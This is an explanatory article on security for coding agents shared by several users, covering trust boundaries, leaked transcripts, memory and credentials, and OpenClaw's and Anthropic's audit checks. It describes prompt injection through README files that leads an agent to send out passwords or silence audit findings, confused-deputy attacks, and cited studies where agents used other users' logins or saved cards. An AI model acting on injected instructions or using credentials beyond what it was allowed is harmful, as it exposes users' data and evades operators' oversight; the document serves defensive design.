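# Shared and dedicated deployments of coding agents, and the security rules each one needs

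## What a coding agent shares when several people use it

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read code, change it and run commands in a loop. One request can lead to dozens of actions. If a programmer types "fix the failing tests", for example, the model runs the test suite, reads the errors, looks for the relevant source files, edits them and runs the tests again. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, divides this work into gathering context, acting and checking the result.

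A programmer can run a coding agent alone on a laptop. A company can also install one on a server for a whole team, or sell access to customers who don't know each other. Rules that are safe enough for the laptop may be unsafe for the customers. The agent's software often cannot detect which situation it is in, so its designers or the people who install it have to assume one. The importance of that assumption depends on what the agent's users share, which is much more than the model.

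### Whose authority the agent uses

The model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies tools, permissions, memory and files, and carries out the model's requests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, similarly describes the harness as managing everything except the model's reasoning. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* contrasts them with OpenClaw, a more general harness whose users send their agent chat messages.

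The operator is the person or organisation that installs, configures and runs the harness. The operator and the user are usually the same person on a laptop, but usually not on a shared server. When the harness runs a command, the operating system checks the account that the harness runs under, not who typed the request. Anthropic tells the individual user, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." An agent used by one person on their own laptop therefore has no more power than that person already has, but when several people send requests to one harness, each of them can do whatever the harness's account can do. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority to use them.

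### Counting tenants

A tenant is a person or group that the system must protect from its other users. A trust boundary is a line across which one party may not use the other's data or authority. The number of tenants therefore depends on which users must be protected from each other, not on how many users there are. Ten colleagues who trust each other and may all see the same code can be one tenant, while two rival clients are two tenants even if each has only one user.

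OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway (the long-running process that receives messages, runs agents and holds their credentials), and it describes that boundary as "a single operator or a mutually trusting team".

Cloud engineers use the word "tenant" more loosely. *Multi-tenancy*, part of the manual for Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs software across many machines, gives no single definition. When several teams in one company share the machines, a tenant is typically a team, and the teams often have some trust in each other. When a vendor serves many customers, a tenant is a group of users who share one copy of the software, perhaps a company or one team inside it. The same organisation may use both senses at once. Engineers often call multi-tenancy "hard" when the tenants do not trust each other, though the manual describes hardness as a broad spectrum.

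The distrust test is more useful for security. A team with its own computing budget may count as a tenant for accounting purposes, even though its members would be willing to show the neighbouring team all their files. The test can also separate colleagues who get on well. If only two of ten employees may read the payroll database, and the agent holds the database password, there is a security boundary between those two and the other eight.

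Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, use one agent on one server. The harness runs under one operating-system account with one home directory, keeps all four people's projects in a single folder, and holds one set of credentials. In case 1, the developers are colleagues and count as one tenant, because each is already allowed to read every repository and use every password the agent can reach. In case 2, they count as four tenants, because each works for a different one of four competing clients, and each client's code must be kept confidential from the other three.

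### Layers that can be shared one at a time

A to D share everything on that server, but they don't have to. The model service is the remote system that receives a prompt and returns the model's output, and users all over the world call the same one. The harness process runs on a machine that the operator chooses. The Claude Agent SDK is a library that lets developers run Claude Code's harness inside their own programs. According to Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK*, each session gets a separate process, so A and B would have different processes even if nothing else separated them.

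Those two processes may still run under one host account, in which case they can open the same files. The operator can also keep credentials in that account, or keep them outside it and have a proxy add the key to each request after it leaves the agent's machine. All four developers' network traffic can leave by one route with one list of permitted destinations, or each tenant can have its own route and list.

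Anthropic's hosted version of Claude Code isolates some things between users and shares others. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, every session gets a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A proxy keeps the user's real GitHub credential outside that machine. But an administrator can define a configuration for the whole organisation, and its environment variables (named values that programs read when they start) go into every member's sessions. Anyone who uses the configuration can read them. A and B would have separate machines and files, but both could still read an API key that an administrator pasted into the shared configuration. Anthropic tells administrators not to put secrets there.

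Dedicating one layer to each tenant still leaves paths for attack through the layers that tenants share. The Kubernetes documentation gives the example of a shared cluster in which each tenant has its own physical or virtual machines. An attacker who breaks out of a container (a process that has its own view of files and network but shares an operating-system kernel with its neighbours) can directly reach only that tenant's workloads. But all tenants still share the cluster's management services, and a skilled attacker could use them to reach the other tenants.

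*Agent deployment models*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, calls a deployment siloed when each tenant has a dedicated set of agents that share no computing resources with any other tenant's. In a pooled deployment, all tenants use the same agents on common infrastructure. A hybrid deployment mixes the two, for instance with one siloed agent and two pooled ones. A service can also mix them by layer. In AWS's *The bridge model*, tenants share the web front end, but each has its own application and storage behind it. These choices need not change how the agent works, since a router in front can send each tenant's requests to the right place.

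"Siloed" and "pooled" describe what tenants share, so applying either term requires first deciding who the tenants are. The four developers' server is siloed in case 1, because it has only one tenant, but the same server is pooled in case 2, because several tenants share it.

Much of the cloud literature treats the choice between shared and dedicated deployments as one of cost and speed. AWS's *AGENTPERF07-BP01 Design efficient multitenant agent deployment models* says that dedicated deployments, or silos, provide strong isolation but cost more, and warns that one busy tenant in a shared pool can slow the rest. It lists giving every tenant a silo, regardless of need, as a mistake. The price argument is weaker for coding agents than for ordinary web software. Anthropic puts a minimal container at roughly $0.05 an hour, while model usage in a single long session can cost dollars. The container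 figure does not include the labour of maintaining many separate installations.

### What the agent leaves on disk and in memory

Unlike an ordinary web service, which can discard everything about a request after handling it, a Claude agent is a long-lived process with a command shell, a working directory and files on the local disk. The table lists what accumulates under the Agent SDK's defaults, with `~` standing for the account's home directory. The last two columns assume that another user can read and write as the same account, as B can with A's material on the example server.

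| State | Default location | What another user could learn | What another user could change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Session transcripts | `~/.claude/projects/` | Prompts, file contents, command output, any password a command printed | The history from which a resumed session continues |
| `CLAUDE.md` memory files | `~/.claude/` and the working directory | Conventions, design decisions, client-specific instructions | Standing instructions for later sessions |
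| Automatic memory | A `memory` folder for each project, beside the transcripts | What the agent has noted about a user's preferences and project | Notes that load into later sessions |
| Settings and login files | `~/.claude/` and `~/.claude.json` | Login credentials, preferences | Permissions, and commands that the harness runs automatically |
| Working directory | The host program's own directory, unless the developer sets another | Source code, unfinished work, secrets in configuration files | The code, tests and build scripts that others will run |
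| Inherited environment | The running process | The key for the model service and any other credential in it | Little in a running session; a change to the host program's environment affects later ones |

Transcripts hold the most information of these. Claude Code writes them as plain text, including whatever passes through a tool, and Anthropic states that the operating system's file permissions are their only protection. Suppose A asks the agent to find out why a database connection fails, and one of the commands prints the database password. The password is now in A's transcript, which Claude Code keeps for 30 days by default. B can ask the agent to search the old transcripts for it, because A and B act through the same account and file permissions don't separate them. In case 1 B could have looked up the password anyway, but in case 2 B's client now has the password to a competitor's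 database.

Memory files carry instructions into later sessions. Giving each developer a separate folder only partly prevents sharing, because the harness loads `CLAUDE.md` from the working directory and every directory above it, as Anthropic's *Use Claude Code features in the SDK* explains. If A works in `/work/a` and B in `/work/b`, the model receives instructions from `/work/CLAUDE.md` in both. Automatic memory, the notes that Claude saves for itself, loads by default even when a developer has told the SDK to ignore the settings files on disk. Anthropic warns developers not to rely on the SDK's defaults to keep tenants apart, and it documents settings that separate tenants within one container. Anthropic has since added that an organisation's centrally managed settings arrive with its login credential, so users who share a credential can also share those settings, even if their filesystems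 are separate.

Shared settings files are a security risk because they can contain hooks, which are shell commands that the harness runs at fixed points in a session. Anyone who can edit the shared file can add a hook to everyone's sessions, and the harness will run it regardless of the model's judgement.

The process environment is easier to overlook because it leaves no file behind. The harness reads its key for the model service from there, and the commands it starts normally inherit the same values. Anthropic offers an optional setting that strips recognised credentials from those commands' environments, and on Linux it also stops shell commands from reading the environments of other processes on the host. Without it, a command the agent runs for B may be able to print the shared key or read the environment of A's process. Claude Code also has a command that saves a snapshot of the process's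 memory to disk. The file contains the full conversation and any credentials the process had, and Anthropic notes that neither the automatic clean-up nor the manual purge deletes it.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An agent can do harm even if B is not malicious, or if there is no B. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The example in Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* is a repository whose README file contains unusual instructions, which Claude Code might incorporate into its actions in ways the operator did not expect. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the problem to technology that does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Training a model to favour real instructions reduces the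 risk, but the risk may never be fully mitigated, according to an NCSC statement in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. Injected text can also persist after the session ends. The Frontier Model Forum describes malicious instructions that enter an agent's memory and resurface in later work, which on a shared server may be another user's work.

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. NCSC proposes thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Suppose C has no access to D's repository, but the agent holds a token that opens both users' repositories. C can ask the agent to fetch D's code, or leave an instruction in a file that D's next session will read. Either way, the server receives a valid token and returns the code, even though nobody has stolen a password and no program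 has malfunctioned in the usual sense.

In case 1, this trick gains C nothing, since C may already read D's repository. But the colleagues' trust in each other does not protect them from a stranger's README. If instructions in the README cause the agent to send every password it can find to an outside server, the colleagues' own passwords are exposed. In case 2, the README may have come in with A's project alone, but the passwords of B, C and D's clients are exposed too.

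## The argument that agent software cannot tell who shares it

The four developers' server is the same in case 1, where they are colleagues who trust each other, and case 2, where they work for competing clients. The cases differ in what the developers owe each other and their clients, and the harness cannot detect that by running any command.

### The argument in four steps

1. Tenancy is a relation among people, which contracts, company rules and personal agreements determine.
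2. A harness can act only on what reaches it, which is accounts, environment variables, files, configuration and messages.
3. Two deployments can match in all of these and still differ in whether their users trust each other.
4. A test that receives the same input returns the same answer. For any such pair of deployments, it is therefore wrong about one of them.

This is an indistinguishability argument, a standard tool in the theory of distributed computing. *Indistinguishability* (Attiya and Ellen, 2014) treats a process's state as its knowledge of the system. To prove a problem unsolvable, one shows that a process cannot obtain the knowledge the problem requires.

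Randomizing the test doesn't help. Suppose that, on the input both cases produce, the test returns "several tenants" with probability q. It is wrong with probability q in case 1 and 1 − q in case 2. These add up to 1, so the test is wrong at least half the time in at least one case. A more capable model would have the same inputs and so the same limit. The agent could ask its users, but then the answer comes from a person, and in case 2 a user who wants a competitor's code has the most reason to reply "yes, we all trust each other".

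Step 3 is the most open to challenge. Four competing clients would probably have four repositories with four company names in them, perhaps with confidentiality notices, and a harness might correctly infer the relation between its users from such evidence most of the time. But a consultancy whose clients had all agreed to let its staff pool their code could have exactly the same repositories. The relation can also change while the machine stays the same, for instance if D accepts a job with a rival on Friday and keeps a working login until the end of the month. So the argument rules out a test that is always right, but not one that is usually right. The value of such a test depends on how much harm its mistakes do.

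### One system account for every customer

In a commercial product, the harness may have even less information about who shares it than on the example server, which has four known people on it. Suppose a company sells a website builder, one of the uses Anthropic suggests for its Agent SDK. When a customer logs in and types a request, the company's program starts a Claude process to carry it out. All of these processes run under the same system account.

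Anthropic recommends checking logins in front of the agent's container, so that another component verifies each user's identity before the agent receives a request. This is sensible, because an agent that can mistake text in a README for an instruction is poorly suited to controlling access. However, the customer's identity then goes no further than the login service unless the company's program passes it on. The Claude process receives only a prompt, a working directory and the environment of the shared account.

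With 200 customers online, the machine runs 200 such processes. One developer running a script that tries 200 prompts in parallel also gets 200 processes, under one account and with one environment. The number of processes therefore measures the workload, not how many people are using the machine.

The format in which models receive messages also doesn't distinguish between users. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on tasks with several users. The interfaces had no separate roles for them, so the researchers put everyone's messages into a single "user" role and attached a name to each. Such a name is only as reliable as whatever put it there. The tests also fixed in advance who outranked whom and who could see which information, so they measured whether a model follows a stated policy, not whether it can work out the policy from the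 conversation. The indistinguishability argument gives a reason to expect that it often couldn't.

### What an identity provider adds

An identity provider is a service that confirms who is logging in, such as a company's single sign-on system. A control plane is the software that accepts requests and assigns them to machines before any harness starts. Either one can report that four accounts used the server this week, which the harness alone may be unable to detect.

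The count narrows the problem. If it is one, and one person uses that account, there are no other users to protect. A count of two or more leaves the question open. If the four developers in case 2 share a login, the count is one, but they still need four boundaries.

OpenClaw supports group chats and other multi-user operation inside a single trust boundary, so several accounts on one gateway are normal. The gateway can also give named teammates different powers through roles that OpenClaw calls "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation". A restriction on a colleague may exist only to prevent accidents. Trust also comes in degrees. AWS's *Tenant Isolation* describes the employees and contractors who share a company's cluster as "semi-trusted", but a list of accounts with the same email domain doesn't show this.

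A better argument for automatic detection is that the harness could check permissions instead of counting accounts. Trust boundaries concern what people are allowed to do, and companies often record that. If the code host lists who may read each repository, the harness could compare those lists with everything the agent can reach, and treat A to D as one tenant only if all four have access to all of it.

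This works for what the records cover, but the harness is relying on people's decisions about what to put in them. The records also often omit what the agent creates. A repository's access list does not cover the transcript of A's session, the password that a command printed into it, or the notes the agent kept about A's preferences. A vendor's customer database has the same limits. It can show that accounts 17 and 18 are billed separately, but the vendor has to decide whether to treat separately billed accounts as separate tenants, which is usually a good policy.

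### Inferred, declared and enforced tenancy

A design can get its answer about tenancy in three ways, which fail differently.

*Inferred* tenancy is the software's guess, based on signs such as the number of people who can message the agent. OpenClaw's security audit guesses this way when it checks for multi-user use. Inference requires no action from the operator, so it can protect an operator who has never thought about whether the agent is shared. It is also the only one of the three that the indistinguishability argument counts against directly.

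*Declared* tenancy comes from the operator, who states it in a setting or builds it into the configuration. Kubernetes has no built-in concept of a tenant, so an administrator creates a namespace, a named division of the cluster, for each party and attaches permissions to it. Similarly, a developer who uses the Agent SDK gives each customer a separate configuration directory. *Harness-MU* (2026) describes a harness for groups in which every user has a fixed profile that governs how the agent treats them. In all of these, the software accepts the operator's declaration without checking it. If an operator declares "one team" in January and adds an outside contractor in June, the declaration is false from June on, but nothing in the configuration will show that.

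Other parts of agent security also rely heavily on declarations. In its instructions for self-hosted environments, Anthropic tells operators to block outbound network traffic except to approved hosts, and says the product cannot verify whether they have.

*Enforced* tenancy means that whoever assigns sessions to machines makes the assumption of a single user true by keeping everyone else off. The agent then doesn't have to infer whether it shares the machine. The chipmaker NVIDIA does this in its Secure Agent Workspace, where each workspace is a virtual machine for a single user. The documentation rules out sharing a workspace and leaves identifying the user to the company's single sign-on. Anthropic's self-hosted runners, which lock to one owner, work on the same principle.

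Enforcement is the strongest of the three, but the assigner still needs a rule for who counts as one party, and that rule is usually based on accounts. If A to D log in with one shared account, a scheduler that gives each account its own machine will put all four on the same machine.

### The cost of a wrong assumption

Whichever way a design settles on an assumption, the assumption can be right or wrong.

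| | The users are in fact one tenant | The users are in fact several tenants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The design assumes one tenant** | Sharing is cheap and useful. Outside attacks such as prompt injection remain. | Users can read or change each other's code, credentials and memory, possibly without anyone noticing. |
| **The design assumes several tenants** | Colleagues pay for separation they don't need, through duplicate installations, lost common memory or refused features. | Tenants pay for separation and get it, as far as the mechanism works. |

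The two mismatches differ in how soon anyone notices them. A developer whose session won't start complains the same day, but a leak between tenants may produce no complaint because the task can still succeed. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tested agents in a simulated world of apps and user accounts, and found 29 runs that passed the official success check while using another user's login. In one, the agent bought the requested earbuds with someone else's saved card. A vendor that adjusts its defaults in response to complaints will therefore tend to move towards defaults that assume one tenant.

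A simple calculation shows how sure a designer should be before allowing a shared installation to run. Let B be the benefit of running when the users trust each other, L the net loss if distrusting parties share the installation, and p the probability that they do. Refusing to run is worth zero. The expected value of running is then

(1 − p) × B − p × L

which is positive when p is below B / (B + L). The rule is to refuse when p exceeds that threshold.

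If, purely for illustration, B = 1 and L = 99, the threshold is p = 1%. At p = 0.5%, running is worth 0.995 − 0.495 = 0.5, so the software should run. At p = 2%, running is worth 0.98 − 1.98 = −1, so it should refuse.

The rule also shows why a fallible test can be worth having. Suppose 50 of 10,000 installations have distrusting users, and a warning sign appears in half of those 50 and in 5% of the rest. About 523 installations show the sign, and 25 of them, or 4.8%, are dangerous. That is well over the threshold, so the software should refuse to run on all 523, even though this will annoy about 498 operators who have done nothing wrong. Among the installations without the sign, the probability falls to about 0.3%, so the software should run on them.

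Instead of sharing or refusing, the operator may be able to separate the users at a cost c. If the separation works, the result is worth B − c whether or not the users trust each other. Separation is better than sharing when c is less than p × (B + L). With the same illustrative numbers and p = 0.5%, separation is better at any cost below 0.5, which is half the benefit of running, even though refusing outright at that probability would be a mistake.

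Finding the numbers is harder than doing the arithmetic. A vendor can't measure p from the data its software sends back, because those data contain only observations that fail to separate case 1 from case 2. It could survey its customers, or set different defaults for laptops and servers on the guess that p differs between them. An operator can estimate p much more easily, because it often knows whether the users are colleagues or competing clients. Refusal also isn't always worth zero, because a developer may respond by switching off the check and sharing the installation anyway.

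The rule also adds up gains and losses that may fall on different people. In case 2 the operator saves the cost of three extra servers, while the clients, who have never heard of the server, bear most of the loss from a leak. Suppose the operator would suffer only 9 of the 99 units of loss. The operator's own threshold is then 1 in 10. At p = 5%, running has an expected value of +0.5 for the operator and −4 for everyone combined, so an operator that counts only its own gains and losses when applying the rule will run an installation that the clients would want refused.

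### One memory directory under two assumptions

The same feature can be useful in a dedicated deployment and a security risk in a shared one, as with Claude Code's automatic memory. Each repository has one memory directory, which all working copies of that repository on the machine share. Every session starts by loading the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file in that directory, whichever is shorter. This is useful for a programmer working alone because once the agent has noted that the tests need a local database, the programmer doesn't have to explain it again.

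In the website builder, the same automatic memory feature chooses its directory by project, and by default every customer's process starts in the host program's own directory, so all 200 customers' sessions use the same memory. A note that the agent writes while serving customer 17 can load into customer 18's next session. Anthropic therefore tells developers to turn automatic memory off in a container that serves several tenants. The directory, its file permissions and the code that loads it are the same on the programmer's laptop, where sharing the directory is an accepted risk. In the website builder, sharing it is a good reason for the software to refuse to start a second customer's session until someone has disabled or divided the memory.

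A team that shares an agent's memory avoids repeating itself but accepts some wrong answers, even when no one means any harm. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose well-meaning users share a memory or a conversation. In one example, a user tells the agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this, and later gives a wrong count to a colleague who meant the calendar year. Depending on the dataset, earlier users' conventions changed the results of 57% to 71% of later runs. The researchers designed those conventions to be capable of causing errors and used an older model, GPT-4o, so the figures show that such errors can happen but not how often an ordinary team would see them. Labelling rules by user doesn't fully prevent the problem. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) reports that coding agents adopted another user's naming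 convention against the current user's rule, even though the prompt stated that other users' rules must not take precedence.

The experiment by So and colleagues is more relevant to users who don't trust each other. They pooled 763 logins belonging to 99 simulated users in one memory, and had the agent's software retrieve the five most relevant notes for each task. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, those notes included another user's login. They tried 54 ways of writing and retrieving the notes, and the exposure rate ranged from 29% to nearly 100%. Only dividing the memory by user eliminated the exposure.

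The agents seldom acted on what they were shown. With notes retrieved in the ordinary way, one model used another person's login in 0 of 60 runs, or in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. That low rate is mildly reassuring for the colleagues in case 1, because they would be harmed only if the agent acted in the wrong account. For the competing clients in case 2, the result is still alarming, because a client loses confidentiality as soon as its password appears in a session that serves a competitor, whether or not the agent uses it.

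Misuse became common when the researchers removed the user's own login from memory and left only someone else's, worded as if it were the user's. All seven models then used it in at least 28 of 35 runs. In paired runs that differed only in whether each note named its owner, adding the names reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. Much of the misuse returned when the researchers wrote the wrong owner's name, and they conclude that the name must come from an authenticated source. In the website builder, that source is the login service, and the agent process has the customer's identity only if the developer passes it along.

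Anthropic treats reused disks on self-hosted runners the same way. All sessions on a runner use one operating-system account, so a later session can read the transcripts from earlier ones. Anthropic permits a disk to outlive the runner if the operator has first locked the runner to one person's account, and tells operators never to reuse a disk across owners.

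## What agent software checks before it warns or refuses

A harness can check its own configuration for settings that make sharing likely, though it can't detect whether its users trust each other. For example, an agent set to answer everyone in a chat room probably has more than one user. Developers have built checks for settings like this. Most print a warning and leave the agent running, while a few stop a session or keep the program from starting.

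The most direct attempt to detect sharing is `security.trust_model.multi_user_heuristic`, a check that OpenClaw (2026) added in version 2026.2.24-beta.1 in late February. It is part of a security audit that an operator starts with `openclaw security audit`.

### The signals behind OpenClaw's multi-user warning

The check reads only the gateway's configuration. In the code that OpenClaw first released, it goes through every messaging channel that the operator has set up, such as Discord or Telegram, and looks for any of these signals:

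- The group policy is `open`.
- The group policy is `allowlist`, and the operator has named at least one group, server, channel or room.
- The direct-message policy is `open`, so anyone can write to the agent.
- A list of permitted senders, for direct messages or for groups, contains an asterisk, which matches everyone.

One signal is enough to produce a finding. Without any, the check reports nothing.

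After finding a signal, the check determines what a person who reaches the agent could do with it. It counts the tools for running commands as exposed if the tool policy permits them, unless the operator has put every session in a sandbox (a restricted environment for the agent's tools). The tools for reading and editing files can also pass if the operator has confined them to the agent's workspace folder. If an agent can run commands with its sandbox off, the finding lists it as exposed even when its file tools work only inside the workspace. This is correct because a shell command can still open files outside the workspace.

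The exposure changes the wording of the finding but not its severity, which is always `warn`. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks*, the project's catalogue as of December 2026, still gives that severity and lists no automatic fix. The warning offers two remedies. If the users may distrust each other, the operator should give them separate gateways and credentials, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines. If the sharing is intentional, the operator should sandbox every session, restrict the tools and keep personal credentials off the gateway. The operator has to choose because the check cannot determine whether the users trust each other.

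An open direct-message policy also triggers a separate finding that the catalogue rates critical. The multi-user warning is therefore most useful when the operator has named particular groups. The people in those groups may not be strangers, and it is unclear whether they need protection from each other.

### Colleagues who trigger it and rivals who don't

The check can flag a safe deployment or miss an unsafe one. For example, it might flag a gateway because its owner has named a Discord server in the configuration, even though the agent's only users there are four colleagues who trust each other. If another gateway takes direct messages from two people at competing companies, the check might miss the risk because the operator has entered only their account numbers and allowed no other access.

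| Setting | Colleagues' gateway | Rivals' gateway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group policy | `allowlist` | `allowlist` |
| Named groups | One Discord server | None |
| Direct-message policy | `pairing` | `allowlist` |
| Permitted senders | The owner | Both rivals, by account number |
| Asterisk in a sender list | No | No |
| Result of the multi-user check | Warning | No finding |

The colleagues get the warning although none of them needs protection from the others. The check doesn't use the server's membership, so the result would be the same if the owner were the only member. OpenClaw's automated test for the feature uses nearly the same configuration, with one server, one permitted channel and no people named, and passes only if the check produces a warning. Under OpenClaw's current trust model, a team whose members trust each other can share one gateway, so this warning is a false alarm.

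The false alarm takes the owner a few minutes to read, while a refusal would leave the four colleagues without their agent. Under the rule in the previous section, refusing makes sense only if users who distrust each other are common enough among the gateways that show the signal. A named group is weak evidence of distrust because group chats are an ordinary way to use OpenClaw, so a warning is easier to defend than a refusal.

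The check reports nothing for the rivals' gateway because it ignores senders whom the operator has listed individually. Yet both rivals can give orders to the same agent, with the same tools and credentials. OpenClaw's *Security* explains that most chat channels, by default, answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message. OpenClaw stores pairing approvals separately from the configured sender lists, so rivals admitted this way wouldn't appear in the check's input.

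Counting names would catch this case. OpenClaw already counts them in another check, which warns when more than 25 senders may use its elevated tools. But a threshold of two would also flag every couple who share an assistant and everyone who writes from both a Telegram and a Discord account. OpenClaw's *Access control* describes a setting that links one person's accounts, but the operator has to fill it in.

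The check also depends on someone running the audit. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* tells operators to run it after any change to the configuration and before exposing the gateway to a network, but an operator who has never thought about sharing may not do so. In the release after the one that added the check, OpenClaw (2026) revised its set-up notices to say that the software assumes a single trusted operator boundary and that shared installations need explicit hardening. People who never run an audit still see these notices, but only during set-up.

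### A separate warning about shared conversations

By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages into one main session, so that a person can start a conversation on one device and continue it on another. On the rivals' gateway, the second rival would therefore join a conversation that already contains the first one's messages. A separate check warns when several senders share the main session, and recommends a setting that gives each sender a separate session on each channel. OpenClaw recommends this setting whenever several people can message the agent, including when the operator has listed them all by name. The rivals' gateway would therefore probably trigger this warning, although it doesn't trigger the multi-user one.

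The recommended setting separates the rivals' conversations but leaves both rivals on one gateway. OpenClaw describes it as hardening for people who cooperate, not as isolation for people who distrust each other. Unless the operator changes other defaults, an agent running outside a sandbox can still read the transcripts of every session on the gateway, so one rival can ask it what the other is working on. Neither warning appears once the operator applies the setting, although the most serious problem remains.

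Two related checks concern groups. One warns when the operator has merged group chats into the main session, where every member of each room shares the context. The other applies only to Discord and warns when the operator has named a server or channel without restricting which members or roles can use the agent there. The owner of the colleagues' agent could satisfy the Discord check by listing the four of them, but the multi-user warning would still appear because naming the server is enough to trigger it.

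### Suppressions as a record of accepted risk

The owner of the colleagues' deployment will see the same false alarm at every audit. OpenClaw lets operators silence it by adding a suppression to the configuration. Each suppression specifies a check and, optionally, text that the finding's title or details must contain. The audit then leaves matching findings out of its summary and main list but keeps them in a separate part of its machine-readable output. It also adds a notice that suppressions are active, which operators can't suppress.

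Suppressing a warning leaves a record, so whoever takes over the gateway can see which hazard the previous owner chose to leave in place. An owner who ignores the warning accepts the same risk but leaves no sign of having considered it. A suppression entry doesn't make the decision correct, since the operator of a group chat full of competitors could write the same one.

A suppression can also stay in force after the facts behind it have changed. In the February code, the multi-user check puts all its signals into a single finding, and the line about named groups gives neither their names nor their number. Suppose the owner suppresses the finding because of the colleagues' Discord server, and in June adds a second server for a client's staff. The finding's text stays the same, so the suppression still hides it. If a new signal appears, the suppression may hide that too, even if it is limited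 to particular text. An asterisk in a Telegram sender list would add a line to the finding, but the suppression would still match the old line. OpenClaw avoids this problem for dangerous configuration flags by reporting each one as a separate finding, so accepting one doesn't hide the next.

An agent that can run shell commands might edit the audit suppressions itself. OpenClaw requires approval before an agent adds or removes one through a shell command, except on gateways that already let the agent run commands without asking. But OpenClaw's documentation says this is the default for a trusted single operator. With that default, instructions hidden in a README could lead the agent to suppress part of the audit without approval. The operator's best chance of catching this would be the notice that suppressions are active.

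### Refusals in Claude Code's self-hosted runner

Anthropic's self-hosted runners execute Claude Code sessions on a customer's own machines, and some of their checks end in refusal. One of these checks concerns the Claude Code settings file that a repository can contain. By default, the runner applies the permissions in that file, so anyone who can commit to the repository can try to give the agent more permissions, for instance by adding another session's folder to the directories it may edit.

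A guard in the runner scans these files for access outside the session's own workspace, for environment variables, and for attempts to override the operator's protections, such as switching off the sandbox. According to Anthropic, the operator chooses the guard's mode. In `warn` mode the runner logs the violation and starts the session anyway, in `enforce` mode it refuses to start the session, and `off` disables the scan.

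Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments reference* gives `warn` as the default, although the company lists enforcing the guard among the steps to take before connecting production systems. The default may be milder partly because the scan counts any environment variable in the settings as a violation, so a harmless repository can fail. Even when set to `enforce`, the guard does not cover hooks in the repository, rules that pre-approve shell commands, or the file that connects the agent to external tool servers. It also treats settings the same way whether a colleague or an attacker committed them.

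The runner prints a fatal error and refuses to start if the operator combines Anthropic-managed git with a capacity of more than one session. Anthropic-managed git sends a session's git traffic through Anthropic, which supplies the GitHub credential of the person who created the session, so the customer's machine doesn't need one. Anthropic's sample configurations for Kubernetes and Docker set the capacity to four, and the company warns that if an operator adds managed git without lowering that number to one, the runner will exit every time it restarts.

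The limit probably exists because the runner deletes and rewrites its account's global git settings before each session, which could disrupt another session in progress. All sessions on one runner belong to the same owner, so this refusal doesn't separate tenants. The capacity is a number in the runner's settings, so this check, unlike OpenClaw's multi-user check, can't wrongly find that its condition is met.

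The runner also checks its configuration files for changes before each session. When the runner starts, it copies the machine's Claude configuration to disk, and each session begins with settings from that copy. The check compares every file in the copy with a digest (a short fingerprint of the original contents) held in memory. If a file has changed, the session fails and the runner accepts no more until someone restarts it. This protects later sessions whether the change came from a rival, a careless colleague or an injected instruction.

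A refusal can also depend on identity. Anthropic's *Customize sessions in self-hosted environments* includes a sample wrapper script, which the runner starts in place of Claude Code once the operator has installed it. The script works in three steps:

1. It verifies the session's signed token and reads from it who created the session.
2. If the creator's identifier begins with `user:`, which marks a human, the script exchanges it for short-lived cloud credentials. Otherwise it exits, and the session doesn't run.
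3. It starts Claude Code with those credentials.

The script rejects sessions whose identifier begins with `agent:`, which means that a bot or agent created them. Anthropic advises operators who serve such sessions to decide explicitly whether to give them a default credential instead. It also warns that if the script extracted the identifier with a slightly different option, a missing identifier would come out as the word "null", and the script could pass that to the credential service as if it were a person's name. The runner separately supplies the creator's email address without verifying the token's signature. Anthropic considers the unverified address good enough for labelling commits but not for issuing credentials.

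The script is useful because it works whether A and B are competing clients or colleagues. Competing clients need different cloud credentials, and giving colleagues separate credentials does little harm. The method fits less well when a session doesn't belong to one person. For example, people can use Claude Tag to start Claude sessions from a Slack channel, and those sessions belong to no individual account. An operator who gives them a default credential has to choose one that everyone able to start such a session is allowed to use.

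### Network restrictions the runner cannot verify

Anthropic acknowledges that the runner also can't verify whether the operator has restricted outbound traffic. This matters because the default settings let the agent use the shell without asking, so only the customer's network can stop a command that sends source code to an outside server.

The runner could partly test this by trying to contact a host that should be out of reach. A successful connection would show that the restriction is missing or incomplete, but a failed one would show only that the network blocked that host at that moment. The test would also require knowing which internal services the operator meant to allow, because a connection to a company's package server looks much like one to its payroll server, and only the operator knows which one the sessions need.

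An operator who has set up a firewall can still leave the cloud provider's metadata service reachable. This service runs at a special local address, and a program can often use it to obtain the machine's own cloud credentials. Anthropic points out that restrictions on the surrounding subnet don't intercept this traffic, so operators have to block it separately, inside or next to the container.

The product also lets the operator decide what to keep on the runner's machine. Any member of the customer's organisation can send a session to any of its self-hosted environments. If an administrator connects Slack channels to an environment, by default anyone in the Slack workspace can start sessions there, even without a Claude account. Anthropic therefore tells operators to keep on these machines only data and credentials that all of those people are allowed to read. To check this, the runner would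 need a list of who may read each file, and often no such list exists.

### Refusals in Hermes Agent and OpenClaw

Hermes Agent, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, also receives requests through messaging platforms. If the operator has neither listed permitted users nor explicitly opened the agent to everyone, the program still starts but denies all unauthorised users. Nous Research's *Security* says the gateway logs a warning about this at start-up. By default, an unknown person who sends a direct message on a chat platform gets a one-time pairing code, and the agent accepts them once its owner approves the code.

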